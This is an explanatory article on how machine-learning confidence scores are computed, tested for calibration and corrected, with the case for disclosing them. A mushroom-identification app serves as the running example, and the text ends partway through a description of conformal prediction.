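# Confidence scores for machine-learning outputs and the case for requiring their disclosure

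## What a confidence score is, and what disclosure would mean

A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, that a machine-learning system attaches to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. Species labels on photographs, face matches and weapon alarms all come with such scores. Some products show the score, but many discard it and show only the answer. Lawmakers and consumer groups have begun to ask whether developers should have to show it. People debating this often overlook that the number a model computes is not, without further work, the chance that the model is right.

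The simplest case is a classifier, a system that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, a forager photographs a yellow mushroom with a phone app that identifies mushrooms, and the app shows "Chanterelle, 92%". Chanterelles are edible, but whether the forager should eat this one depends on how the app produced the 92%.

### From internal values to a percentage

For each species on its list, the neural network inside the app computes an internal value, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be of any size, and they can be negative. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1. With K species and logits z₁ to z_K, the number for species k is

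$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose the list has only three species, and the photo yields logits of 6.0 for chanterelle, 3.3 for false chanterelle and 2.0 for the deadly splendid webcap. The exponentials are about 403, 27 and 7.4. Dividing each by their total gives 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The app picks the largest and displays it as 92%. *Neural Clamping* (2022), a paper on correcting such scores, describes the same steps for networks in general.

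The shares sum to 1 because of the division, so their sum doesn't indicate how often the app is right. Halving all three logits lowers the chanterelle's share to 72%, and doubling them raises it to 99.5%. The order of the species stays the same, so three apps that differed only in this scaling would make the same mistakes on the same photos but show different percentages. At most one app's percentages could match how often it is right, and the softmax formula doesn't determine which app that is.

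Training does push scores somewhat towards accurate probabilities. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that developers have long paired softmax with cross-entropy, a training penalty that grows as the score on the correct class shrinks. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave trustworthy probabilities on two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported, "with great surprise", that newer and more accurate networks no longer did. According to Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, nobody should expect raw softmax values to match observed accuracy.

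The raw scores still carry some information. On one dataset that *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* discusses, softmax scores separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 84%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A prediction with a high score is usually more likely to be right than one with a low score, but the percentage doesn't show how much more likely.

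Softmax divides a total of 1 among the species on a model's list, so a mushroom that is missing from the list still gets a name and a percentage. The percentage may well be high, since models tend to be confident on data unlike any they have seen (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2022) found in *Automatic Fungi Recognition* that the apps then on sale listed 210, 530 and 900 species, while volunteers for the Atlas of Danish Fungi had recorded about 8,300 in Denmark alone.

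The scores also reflect the mix of photos in the training set. Picek and colleagues give the correction: divide each score by the species' share of the training photos, multiply by its share in the place where the model is used, and rescale so that the scores total 1. Suppose the imaginary app was trained on ten times as many photos of chanterelles as of either lookalike, and the forager is in a wood where all three are equally common. With the same photo and the same network, the chanterelle's score falls from 92% to 53%, and the deadly webcap's rises from 2% to 12%.

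### Score, confidence, accuracy and threshold

The 0.92 that comes out of softmax is a raw score. By printing it as a percentage beside the name, the developer offers it as confidence, that is, as the probability that the answer is correct. Whether it deserves that reading is an empirical matter. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) states the condition:

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

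Here ŷ is the class the system chose, y the true class and p̂ the stated confidence. In practice someone collects all the photos on which the app printed 92%, asks a mycologist what the mushrooms were, and counts. If 92% of the names were right, and the same holds at 60% and 75% and everywhere else, the confidence is calibrated. (Researchers condense such comparisons into measures like the expected calibration error.)

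That definition covers only the top answer. *Calibration of Neural Networks* also gives a stricter one, which requires the score for every class to match how often that class is correct. Davis argues that testing should ideally extend that far. A forager has good reason to want the stricter version, because if one in ten of the mushrooms scored "splendid webcap, 2%" really are splendid webcaps, the app is dangerously understating a risk that the screen may not even show.

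Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of right answers over a whole set of cases. An app that is right on half of all photos can still be right on 92% of the ones where it prints 92%. If an app with 49% accuracy printed "49%" on every photo, its scores would match how often its top answers were right, but users could not use them to tell a clear photo from a hopeless one.

An accuracy figure also depends on the test that produced it. Picek and colleagues report that FungiVision, their recognition system for the Danish atlas, reaches nearly 93% accuracy when combined with human reviewers. When they adjusted scores for a setting in which all species are equally common, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 52.6%. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three popular apps on photos of 78 specimens received by a poisons centre and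 a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. The best app, Picture Mushroom, correctly identified 49% of specimens overall and 44% of the poisonous ones. It identified 60% of the death caps, while an app with only 35% accuracy overall identified 67%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval around the 49% ran from 0 to 100, so the ranking of the apps is uncertain, but 49% is still far below 93%.

The threshold is the score, chosen by a person, above which a system gives an answer or raises an alarm. If one developer sets it at 0.5 and another at 0.95, a photo that scores 0.92 would produce "Chanterelle" in the first app and "Not sure" in the second. The plant app Flora Incognita gives no suggestion below 0.2, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, since a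 biodiversity survey can tolerate misidentifications that would be dangerous to a cook.

None of the four quantities is the probability that the mushroom is safe to eat. The Chinese state television report *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026) describes a family of three in Guizhou who cooked wild mushrooms in July 2026 after an AI tool had returned "non-toxic". All three fell ill. Experts in the report explained that such tools first compare the photo with labelled pictures and then look up whether the matching species is poisonous. The 92% would apply only to the match, and a wrong match could make the toxicity verdict wrong too.

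### Wrong without a number, wrong with an inflated one

Most mushroom apps give the forager a name without a probability. A test of 12 identification tools in the journal *npj Science of Food* found that even the best failed on almost one photo in seven, and the worst on more than nine in ten. South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, which reported the test, explains that the software produces a ranked list of probabilities but shows the user only one name. The user sees the same answer whether the software gives chanterelle a 92% probability or gives chanterelle 35% and webcap 30%. The user has to decide how much to trust the app on some other basis, perhaps that its last five answers happened to be right, and then trusts good and bad answers equally.

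General-purpose chatbots pose the same problem. The company Quesma gave recent models 1,040 mushroom photos and asked for the five most likely species in order, without confidence scores. The models' first guess for the deadly fool's funnel was an edible species 49% of the time. For the splendid webcap, it was an edible species 27% of the time, sometimes the chanterelle. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that recognition apps can falsely reassure people and delay a visit to a doctor.

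An inflated score does a different kind of harm, because it leads users to underestimate their risk. Suppose the app prints 92% on a thousand photos and is right on 750 of them. A forager who trusts the figure expects 80 errors but is exposed to 250. Worse, the app's overconfidence defeats sensible precautions, such as never eating anything scored below 90%. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that people overseeing a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and that an overconfident system gives them bad grounds for deciding.

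A name shown without a score can be fixed by adding information, but an inflated score has to be tested. A rule that only required developers to display their raw scores would replace many missing scores with inflated ones. That might still be an improvement, since even a miscalibrated score tends to rank good answers above bad ones. But the forager has to decide whether this mushroom is likely enough to be safe, and a ranking doesn't settle that.

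### Rain as the familiar case

Weather forecasters have published probabilities for individual events for decades. According to Winkler and Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975), the Travelers Weather Service began giving rain percentages in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The US weather service followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and started a nationwide programme in 1965. The public got the numbers at different times in different places. Diemer's *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (1966) shows that western stations were still making practice forecasts, marked as not for public release, between October 1965 and March 1966. *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973) dates the system's introduction to spring 1966.

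The bureau defined the event in advance as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official rain gauge during a stated period, often twelve hours. During the practice period, stations compared their forecasts with the gauge readings, checking whether rain fell on half of the occasions when they had given 50%. Early on, forecasters gave probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% too often, and the regional office warned them about it before extending the programme. Local stations eventually beat a forecast of each place's normal rain frequency by an average of 21% over the first 36 hours, and by 6% over the next 36. The bureau also kept the probability separate from the threshold for mentioning rain. From 1966, forecasters mentioned rain in the wording of a forecast only when its probability was at least 30%.

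Anyone with a notebook can repeat the check, because the forecasts and gauge readings are public, and each day brings a new forecast whose outcome is known within a day or so. Users of the mushroom app can't easily do the same. Its scores are stored on a phone or a company's server, and a forager who throws the mushroom away never learns what it was. Identifying it reliably takes a mycologist and sometimes a DNA test, so someone other than the user has to compare the scores with the correct identifications.

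Rain percentages also show that a calibrated number can mislead when people disagree about which event it refers to. Officially, the figure is the chance of rain at each point, averaged over the forecast area. Winkler and Murphy cite a survey of almost 700 of the service's own forecasters in which only 40.1% preferred that definition, while 35.6% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Since even professionals disagree about rain percentages, a score such as "92%" beside a mushroom identification needs a short explanation of what it is the probability of.

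### Three different demands

People who want AI developers to "disclose accuracy" may mean any of three things. Probability disclosure means telling the user the confidence attached to an individual output. Performance disclosure means publishing how accurate a system is over many cases, along with the metric and test conditions. Training-data disclosure means publishing what data a model was trained on.

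| Demand | What it could look like for a mushroom app | Who would mainly receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability disclosure | "Chanterelle 92%, false chanterelle 6%, splendid webcap 2%" | The user, at the moment of decision |
| Performance disclosure | "Correct on 49% of 78 specimens from Victoria, and on 44% of the poisonous ones" | Buyers comparing products, regulators, and the public through journalists and researchers |
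| Training-data disclosure | "295,938 images of 1,604 species, from observations in Denmark up to the end of 2020" | Regulators and expert buyers, and the public if the developer publishes it openly |

The weather service compared two of these, performance measures and probabilities, in 1965. In a June memorandum that Diemer reprints, George Cressman, who directed the national meteorological services, wrote that verification would yield many reliable performance measures, but that these often proved "difficult for the average layman to understand or to use". He preferred probabilities for the public. The bureau still needed the performance figures to find out whether its probabilities were any good, and a regulator looking at the mushroom app would need such figures for the same reason.

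A general warning falls outside all three. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, has called on businesses to disclose their use of AI in mushroom identification and to remind users constantly that it makes mistakes. That reminder applies equally to every answer, so it cannot help a forager distinguish the chanterelle identification scored at 92% from the one scored at 35%.

Of the three, training data is the least useful to someone in the woods but the most useful for working out where an app will fail. The Danish dataset in the table leaves out every species with 30 images or fewer, so an expert can see in advance that a model built on it has no class for the rarest fungi, and that there is little reason to expect it to work in Guizhou. Picek and colleagues could not find even a list of the species covered by Picture Mushroom, the app that later came top in the Australian test.

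## Testing whether a score can be read as a probability

Testing whether a score can be read as a probability mostly involves counting how often answers with that score are correct. The tester needs cases with known answers and the system's answer and score for each, but doesn't need to see inside the model. A buyer or a regulator can therefore run the test as well as the developer can.

### The procedure

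The tester starts by collecting labelled cases that were not used in training. For the mushroom app, these would be photos of specimens that a mycologist has identified. Training photos are unsuitable because a large network can learn to name almost all of them correctly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new photos. The app will also look better than it is if the training and test sets contain different photos of the same mushroom. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied programs that detect faked faces, and split the images so that no person appeared in both the half used to adjust the scores and the half used to test them.

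Next, the tester runs the system on every case and records its top answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The tester then sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence, called bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that fifteen bins of equal width is the most popular choice. Within each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers.

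Suppose the test set has 1,000 photos and, to keep the arithmetic short, the app only ever prints three percentages.

| Stated confidence | Photos | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 points |

The last step is to plot the table as a reliability diagram, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the app were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Its three points all lie below the diagonal, so it is overconfident at every level. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so a careful tester adds a bar chart of the group sizes or error bars on the points. *VOLTA* (2026) mentions a Python package, Calzone, that draws the error bars.

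### Expected calibration error

Calibration requires accuracy to match stated confidence at every level. The expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates how far a system departs from that condition on average:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

M is the number of groups, n is the number of cases, n_m is the number of cases in group m, and acc_m and conf_m are that group's accuracy and average confidence. For the app, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085, so its stated confidence is off by 8.5 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also defines a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, here 0.10.

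Because the formula takes absolute values, it loses the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes reporting overconfidence and underconfidence as separate amounts. A cruder fix is to subtract overall accuracy from average confidence, which for the app is 81% minus 72.5%, or +8.5 points. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows why the sign matters. When a tenth of a model's training labels were wrong, its ECE barely moved, from 7.0% to 6.4%. But the average gap went from +6.6 points to −4.6, so an overconfident model had become an underconfident one. (That was a single run.)

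### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a rival app prints 72.5% on every photo and is right on 725 of the 1,000. All its answers fall into one group, with no gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is 0, compared with 0.085 for the first app. But because its score is the same for every photo, it doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The first app's scores separate answers that are right 86% of the time from answers that are right half the time.

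The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and o_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A correct answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Over the 1,000 photos, the first app scores 0.186 and the rival 0.199. Lower is better, so the overconfident app scores about 7% better than the perfectly calibrated one.

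If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the system states p, the expected contribution to the Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is fixed once the system has chosen its answer, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE isn't one. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that uninformative models can minimise ECE trivially, and reports a method of combining models that was among the worst on ECE in its tests but came second on every other measure.

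The Brier score also splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Uncertainty is the Brier score an app would get by always reporting its overall accuracy, 72.5%, as its confidence. It is 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.1994 for both apps. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a larger value is worse, despite the name. It is 0.0076 for the first app and 0 for the rival. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall 72.5%, and is 0.0209 for the first app and 0 for the rival. The first app's inflated percentages worsen its Brier score slightly, but sorting good answers from bad improves it by nearly three times as much. If the app kept its groups but displayed 86%, 65% and 50%, its Brier score would improve to 0.178.

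Biswas measured reliability and resolution for 61 pairings of a deepfake detector with a method of making fakes. After an adjustment that used labelled examples of the same fakes, reliability, where lower is better, was below 0.006 for every pairing, even when the detector was little better than guessing. Resolution was high only where the detector was good at telling fakes from real faces. Adjustment can therefore make a weak detector's percentages accurate, but they will mostly stay close to the average.

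Log loss, the cross-entropy penalty used in training, is another proper scoring rule:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

This version of log loss scores only whether the top answer was right. The version for all classes takes the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the true class. The first app scores 0.573 and the rival 0.588, the same ranking as under the Brier score. The two measures differ mainly in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 95% adds about 3.0 to the log-loss sum, one at 99.9% adds 6.9, and one at 100% makes the sum infinite, whereas no single answer can add more than 1 to the Brier sum. That severity suits uses where a confident mistake could kill someone, but it also means that one mislabelled test photo can ruin the figure.

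Even a real difference in calibration can matter less than a difference in accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared two image models when the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower overall penalty as long as the system declined no more than about 70% of cases.

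### Choices that change the result

Two testers can correctly calculate different ECEs for the same system because the formula leaves several choices open, most notoriously the number of groups. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) divides nine predictions into five groups and gets an ECE of 0.104. Dividing the same predictions into ten groups gives 0.176. One prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, on the border between two groups, and moving it from the lower group to the upper raises the ECE further, to 0.236.

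The two errors in the nine-case toy example also affect large tests. If groups are too wide, opposite mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a group running from 60% to 80% contains 100 photos scored at 62%, of which 72 are right, and 100 scored at 78%, of which 68 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the group adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is ten points off. Groups that are too narrow contain few cases, so their accuracy differs from the stated confidence by chance. The ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so chance differences in either direction increase it.

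Roelofs and colleagues showed the effect of luck by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. They drew 200 cases, computed the ECE with 15 equal-width groups, and repeated this a million times. The ECE was consistently large, although the true error was zero. They advise giving each group the same number of cases, which reduced the bias, and using more groups only as the test set grows. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, have since derived the number of groups that minimises a theoretical bound on the bias.

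The choice of groups can reverse a study's conclusion. Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of image models, the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE depending on the number of groups. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of language models, found that switching from equal-width to equal-count groups changed the ECE by up to 0.037, even though the answers and scores were identical. An advertised ECE of 0.03 therefore means little unless the developer also states the number of groups, how they were formed and how many cases each contained.

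Equal-count groups can also produce a misleading ECE when many cases share one score. Suppose the results file for the rival app, which always prints 72.5%, lists all the wrong answers before the right ones. Software that divides tied cases in file order will create some groups with 0% accuracy and others with 100%, and calculate an ECE of about 0.40 when the true figure is 0. Biswas found this error in his own earlier results, where the software had calculated 0.268 instead of 0.008. Shuffling tied cases before grouping them removes the problem.

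#### How many cases

The standard error of a group's accuracy a, measured on n cases, is √(a(1 − a)/n), and a 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of a. For the first app, that range is 83% to 89% in the 95% group and 60% to 70% in the 75% group. Both ranges are below the stated figures, so luck can't explain the shortfalls. The 55% group has only 200 photos, and its range of 43% to 57% includes the stated figure, so the tester can't be sure the app is overconfident there.

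The same reasoning shows how large an ECE to expect from chance alone. A perfectly calibrated app that gave these three percentages in the same proportions would typically have an ECE of about 0.016 on 1,000 photos and about 0.05 on 100. The measured 0.085 is therefore convincing evidence of miscalibration on the larger test but only suggestive on the smaller one. A tester with fifteen groups can estimate the ECE expected from chance by simulation, marking each answer right or wrong at random with the stated probabilities.

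#### Top answer or all classes

ECE in its usual form covers only the top answer, so the stricter kind of calibration, which covers every class, needs its own test. One option is to test each class separately. For the mushroom app, the tester would gather every photo that scored around 2% for splendid webcap, whatever the app's top answer was, and check whether about 2% of them were webcaps. Repeating this for all species and averaging the gaps gives a class-wise ECE. But with hundreds of species, almost all the scores are near zero and almost all the gaps are tiny, so a serious error on the webcap might barely change the average. Reporting the dangerous species individually makes more sense. An even stricter test takes all photos with the same set of scores, such as 70%, 20% and 10% for the same three species, and checks that the true species occur in those proportions. Few test sets contain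 enough matching photos to do this.

#### Whose labels count as correct

A wrong label in the test set makes a correct answer look wrong. If the mycologist misidentifies 5% of specimens at random, answers that are correct 95% of the time will appear correct only about 90% of the time, and a calibrated app will look overconfident. In other fields, experts may disagree about what a picture shows. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) counts such ambiguity as a neglected source of calibration error in medical imaging and self-driving cars. Testers often take a majority vote, but Pavlovic describes keeping the split instead, so that a picture on which seven of ten people say "animal" should get a score near 70%. The score then represents the share of people who would agree with the answer, rather than the chance that it is right.

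### Calibrated overall, overconfident for one group

A system can pass the test overall and still mislead users about an identifiable kind of case. Suppose the app gives 1,000 photos a score of 80% and gets 800 of them right. The tester then separates out the photos of young mushrooms, whose caps haven't opened.

| Photos scored at 80% | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature mushrooms | 800 | 680 | 85% |
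| Young mushrooms | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The overall gap is zero because underconfidence on mature mushrooms offsets overconfidence on young ones. A forager who mostly picks young mushrooms expects one error in every five identifications and gets two. No overall figure or diagram will show this, so the tester has to think of separating young mushrooms from mature ones before the test and record which are which.

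Some real systems are better calibrated for some groups than for others. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured how far one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy when it predicted people's survey answers. The gap ranged from 1.7 percentage points for people in the "Asian/Other" category with some college education to 11.6 for Hispanic college graduates. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays was worst calibrated on images from one kind of X-ray machine, but found no difference in calibration between the sexes. The images from that machine included the fewest positive cases, so part of the difference between machines may be noise.

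A system can rank cases equally well in each group and still give miscalibrated scores. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) used 10,982 skin images to test the program that won a 2020 melanoma-detection contest. It ranked images about equally well for men and women. But a statistical test that searches for miscalibrated subgroups without a predefined list found miscalibration, linked mostly to the patient's age. The program was more prone to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. The researchers set the test's tolerance to zero, so their result shows that some group's scores are wrong but not that the error is large enough to change a diagnosis.

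Computer scientists have a name for the stronger requirement that scores be right within each of many overlapping groups. They call it multicalibration, after *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which proved that a predictor can achieve it for any collection of large groups without becoming much more complex. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an error measure that, for simple groups, amounts to

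$$\max_{g}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(o - p)\,\mathbf{1}_g\bigr]\,\bigr|$$

where o is the outcome, p the stated probability, and 1_g equals 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else. The young mushrooms make up a fifth of the photos and have a gap of 0.20, so they contribute 0.04. If they made up a hundredth of the photos, the same gap would contribute only 0.002. By this measure a small group can be badly served without much effect on the total, so a regulator who cares about small groups should ask for each group's own gap and its number of cases.

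Group sizes matter because chance alone tends to give smaller groups a larger ECE. An earlier version of Biswas's study reported significant differences in calibration between demographic groups. These differences disappeared when he corrected how the software handled tied scores, and with only 70 people in the data, the estimates were too uncertain to show a gap in either direction. A developer who tests fifty subgroups should also expect two or three to fail at the usual 5% significance level even if all of them are well calibrated.

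### What tests of image models have found

One set of experiments did much to establish the belief that neural networks are overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Chuan Guo and three colleagues at Cornell trained then-leading networks on standard collections of images and texts, and computed the ECE on held-out test cases using 15 groups. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The sharpest contrast was on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%, and its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos in 1,000 categories, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.48%.

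The Cornell group traced the problem to training. Once a large network names nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its log loss by pushing its scores closer to 100%. In one run, the error rate on the test images fell from 29% to 27% during the final phase, but log loss got worse because the network was estimating its chances of being right less accurately. Worse calibration was also associated with greater depth and width, and with reduced use of weight decay, a technique that penalises large internal values. The researchers didn't claim that any of these was the cause. They also found that dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number, a method called temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error.

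In 2021, Minderer and colleagues at Google tested 180 image models from 16 families. Newer designs such as the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher expected calibration error (ECE). Increasing the preliminary training data from 1.3 million images to 300 million made no consistent difference to calibration. The researchers suspected that network design mattered more.

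*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models were underconfident on ImageNet, a reversal of the earlier pattern of overconfidence. One of these models, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of similar photos, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, but the models had not improved. Their accuracy dropped more than their confidence did, which narrowed the gap between the two. The older models started with a smaller gap, and their ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

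The newer models' behaviour didn't carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four kinds of network on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images, networks built on convolution (the sliding filters in ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than transformers on all four collections, and ECE again rose with error. They attribute the earlier robustness to extensive training on large amounts of similar data, which a hospital rarely has. A company that adapts ConvNeXt to identify mushrooms is in a similar position, so it can't assume from the ImageNet results that its percentages will be too low rather than too high.

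Studies from 2026 still report a lot of overconfidence in specialised uses. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, every chest X-ray model was miscalibrated to some degree, mostly through overconfidence. Biswas found ECEs from 0.02 to 0.58 in unadjusted deepfake detectors, with the largest errors on the kinds of fake they were worst at spotting. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings for models that give written answers to questions about images. A broad survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still says that miscalibration is usually overconfidence, though it relies partly on the 2017 paper for that. Underconfidence is well documented for a few recent models on ImageNet, but overconfidence remains the more likely fault in a model adapted to a narrow task with limited data.

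## Correcting a miscalibrated score, and when the correction fails

A developer whose app fails the calibration test can usually fix the scores without retraining the network, by adding a small formula that turns the raw score into a better percentage. The developer fits the formula to labelled photos that weren't used in training, then checks the result on another set. The *Probability calibration* page in the manual for scikit-learn, a popular software library, explains that fitting the formula to the training photos would push the corrected scores too close to 0 and 1.

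### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mushroom is a splendid webcap. The network computes one internal value, z, and the developer fits two numbers, a and b, in the formula

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

A search finds the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. Changing a stretches or compresses the scores, and changing b moves them all up or down. With a = 1 and b = 0 the formula returns the network's own score, so a z of 3 gives 95%. If the fitted values were a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the same photo would get 73%.

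Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so a few dozen cases can be enough for a rough estimate, and the scikit-learn documentation recommends it for small samples. But its formula can only produce one family of S-shaped curves. It works best when the errors at high scores mirror those at low scores, which may not be true when one class is rare.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose the app gives 400 held-out answers, 100 each at raw scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and is right on 50%, 66%, 62% and 85% of them, respectively. The dip from 66% to 62% breaks the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their combined accuracy, 64%. The app would then print 50%, 64%, 64% and 85%.

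Isotonic regression can repair any distortion that keeps the scores in order, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. According to scikit-learn, it matches or beats Platt scaling once there are roughly 1,000 cases. With fewer, the steps it fits reflect chance patterns in the sample. If the dozen highest-scored answers all happened to be right, the app would show 100% for every later photo that scored as high. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (2015) notes that isotonic regression often produces miscalibrated probabilities in practice.

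Poor raw scores are no reason to reject a model that is otherwise good. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, tried both corrections on many kinds of model. Corrected boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities, ahead of the neural networks, whose raw scores were already good.

### Temperature scaling

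An app that chooses among hundreds of species needs a correction that handles all of them at once. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Suppose a photo yields logits of 4 for chanterelle, 2 for false chanterelle and 1 for splendid webcap.

| | Chanterelle | False chanterelle | Splendid webcap |
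|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Score at T = 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Logits divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score at T = 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

The chanterelle stays first at any temperature, so the correction doesn't change accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score, and one below 1 raises it. The developer picks the temperature with the lowest log loss on held-out cases, which takes a fraction of a second.

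Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it is unlikely to overfit. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier for 200 bird species had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.092. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.019 and isotonic regression to 0.052. A more elaborate formula, with about 40,000 numbers to fit and only 2,897 photos to fit them on, raised the error to 0.211.

The method also works on the newer, underconfident image models. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. Isotonic regression did even better on ImageNet, where held-out photos are plentiful, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on their four medical collections. I expect the medical result to be the better guide for a mushroom app with a few hundred identified specimens.

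A single temperature moves all the app's percentages in the same direction, so it can't correct an app that is underconfident on mature mushrooms and overconfident on young ones, unless the developer can tell the two apart and fit a temperature for each.

### Averaging several models

A developer with more computing power can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their scores. Where the networks agree, the average stays high. If three of them give chanterelle 92%, 88% and 45%, the app shows 75%. The lower score reflects their disagreement, which a formula applied to the first network alone could not detect. The group, which engineers call an ensemble, is also usually more accurate than its members.

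An ensemble takes more computation than a single network because every network must run on every photo. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that five networks gave most of the benefit of fifty. Averaging also pulls scores away from 0 and 1, which can make an ensemble of well-calibrated models underconfident, so the ensemble may need its own temperature.

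Whether to correct an ensemble's scores before or after averaging depends on whether the developer expects the data to change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that correcting the average gave better calibration on familiar data, while correcting each member first gave better calibration when the data changed.

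### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single percentage with a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. For an error rate of 10% and 99 labelled photos that the network has not trained on, it works as follows:

1. For each photo, compute 1 minus the score that the app gave to the true species. A large result means that the app gave the right answer a low score.
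2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off. In general, with n photos and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new photo, list every species for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the cut-off.

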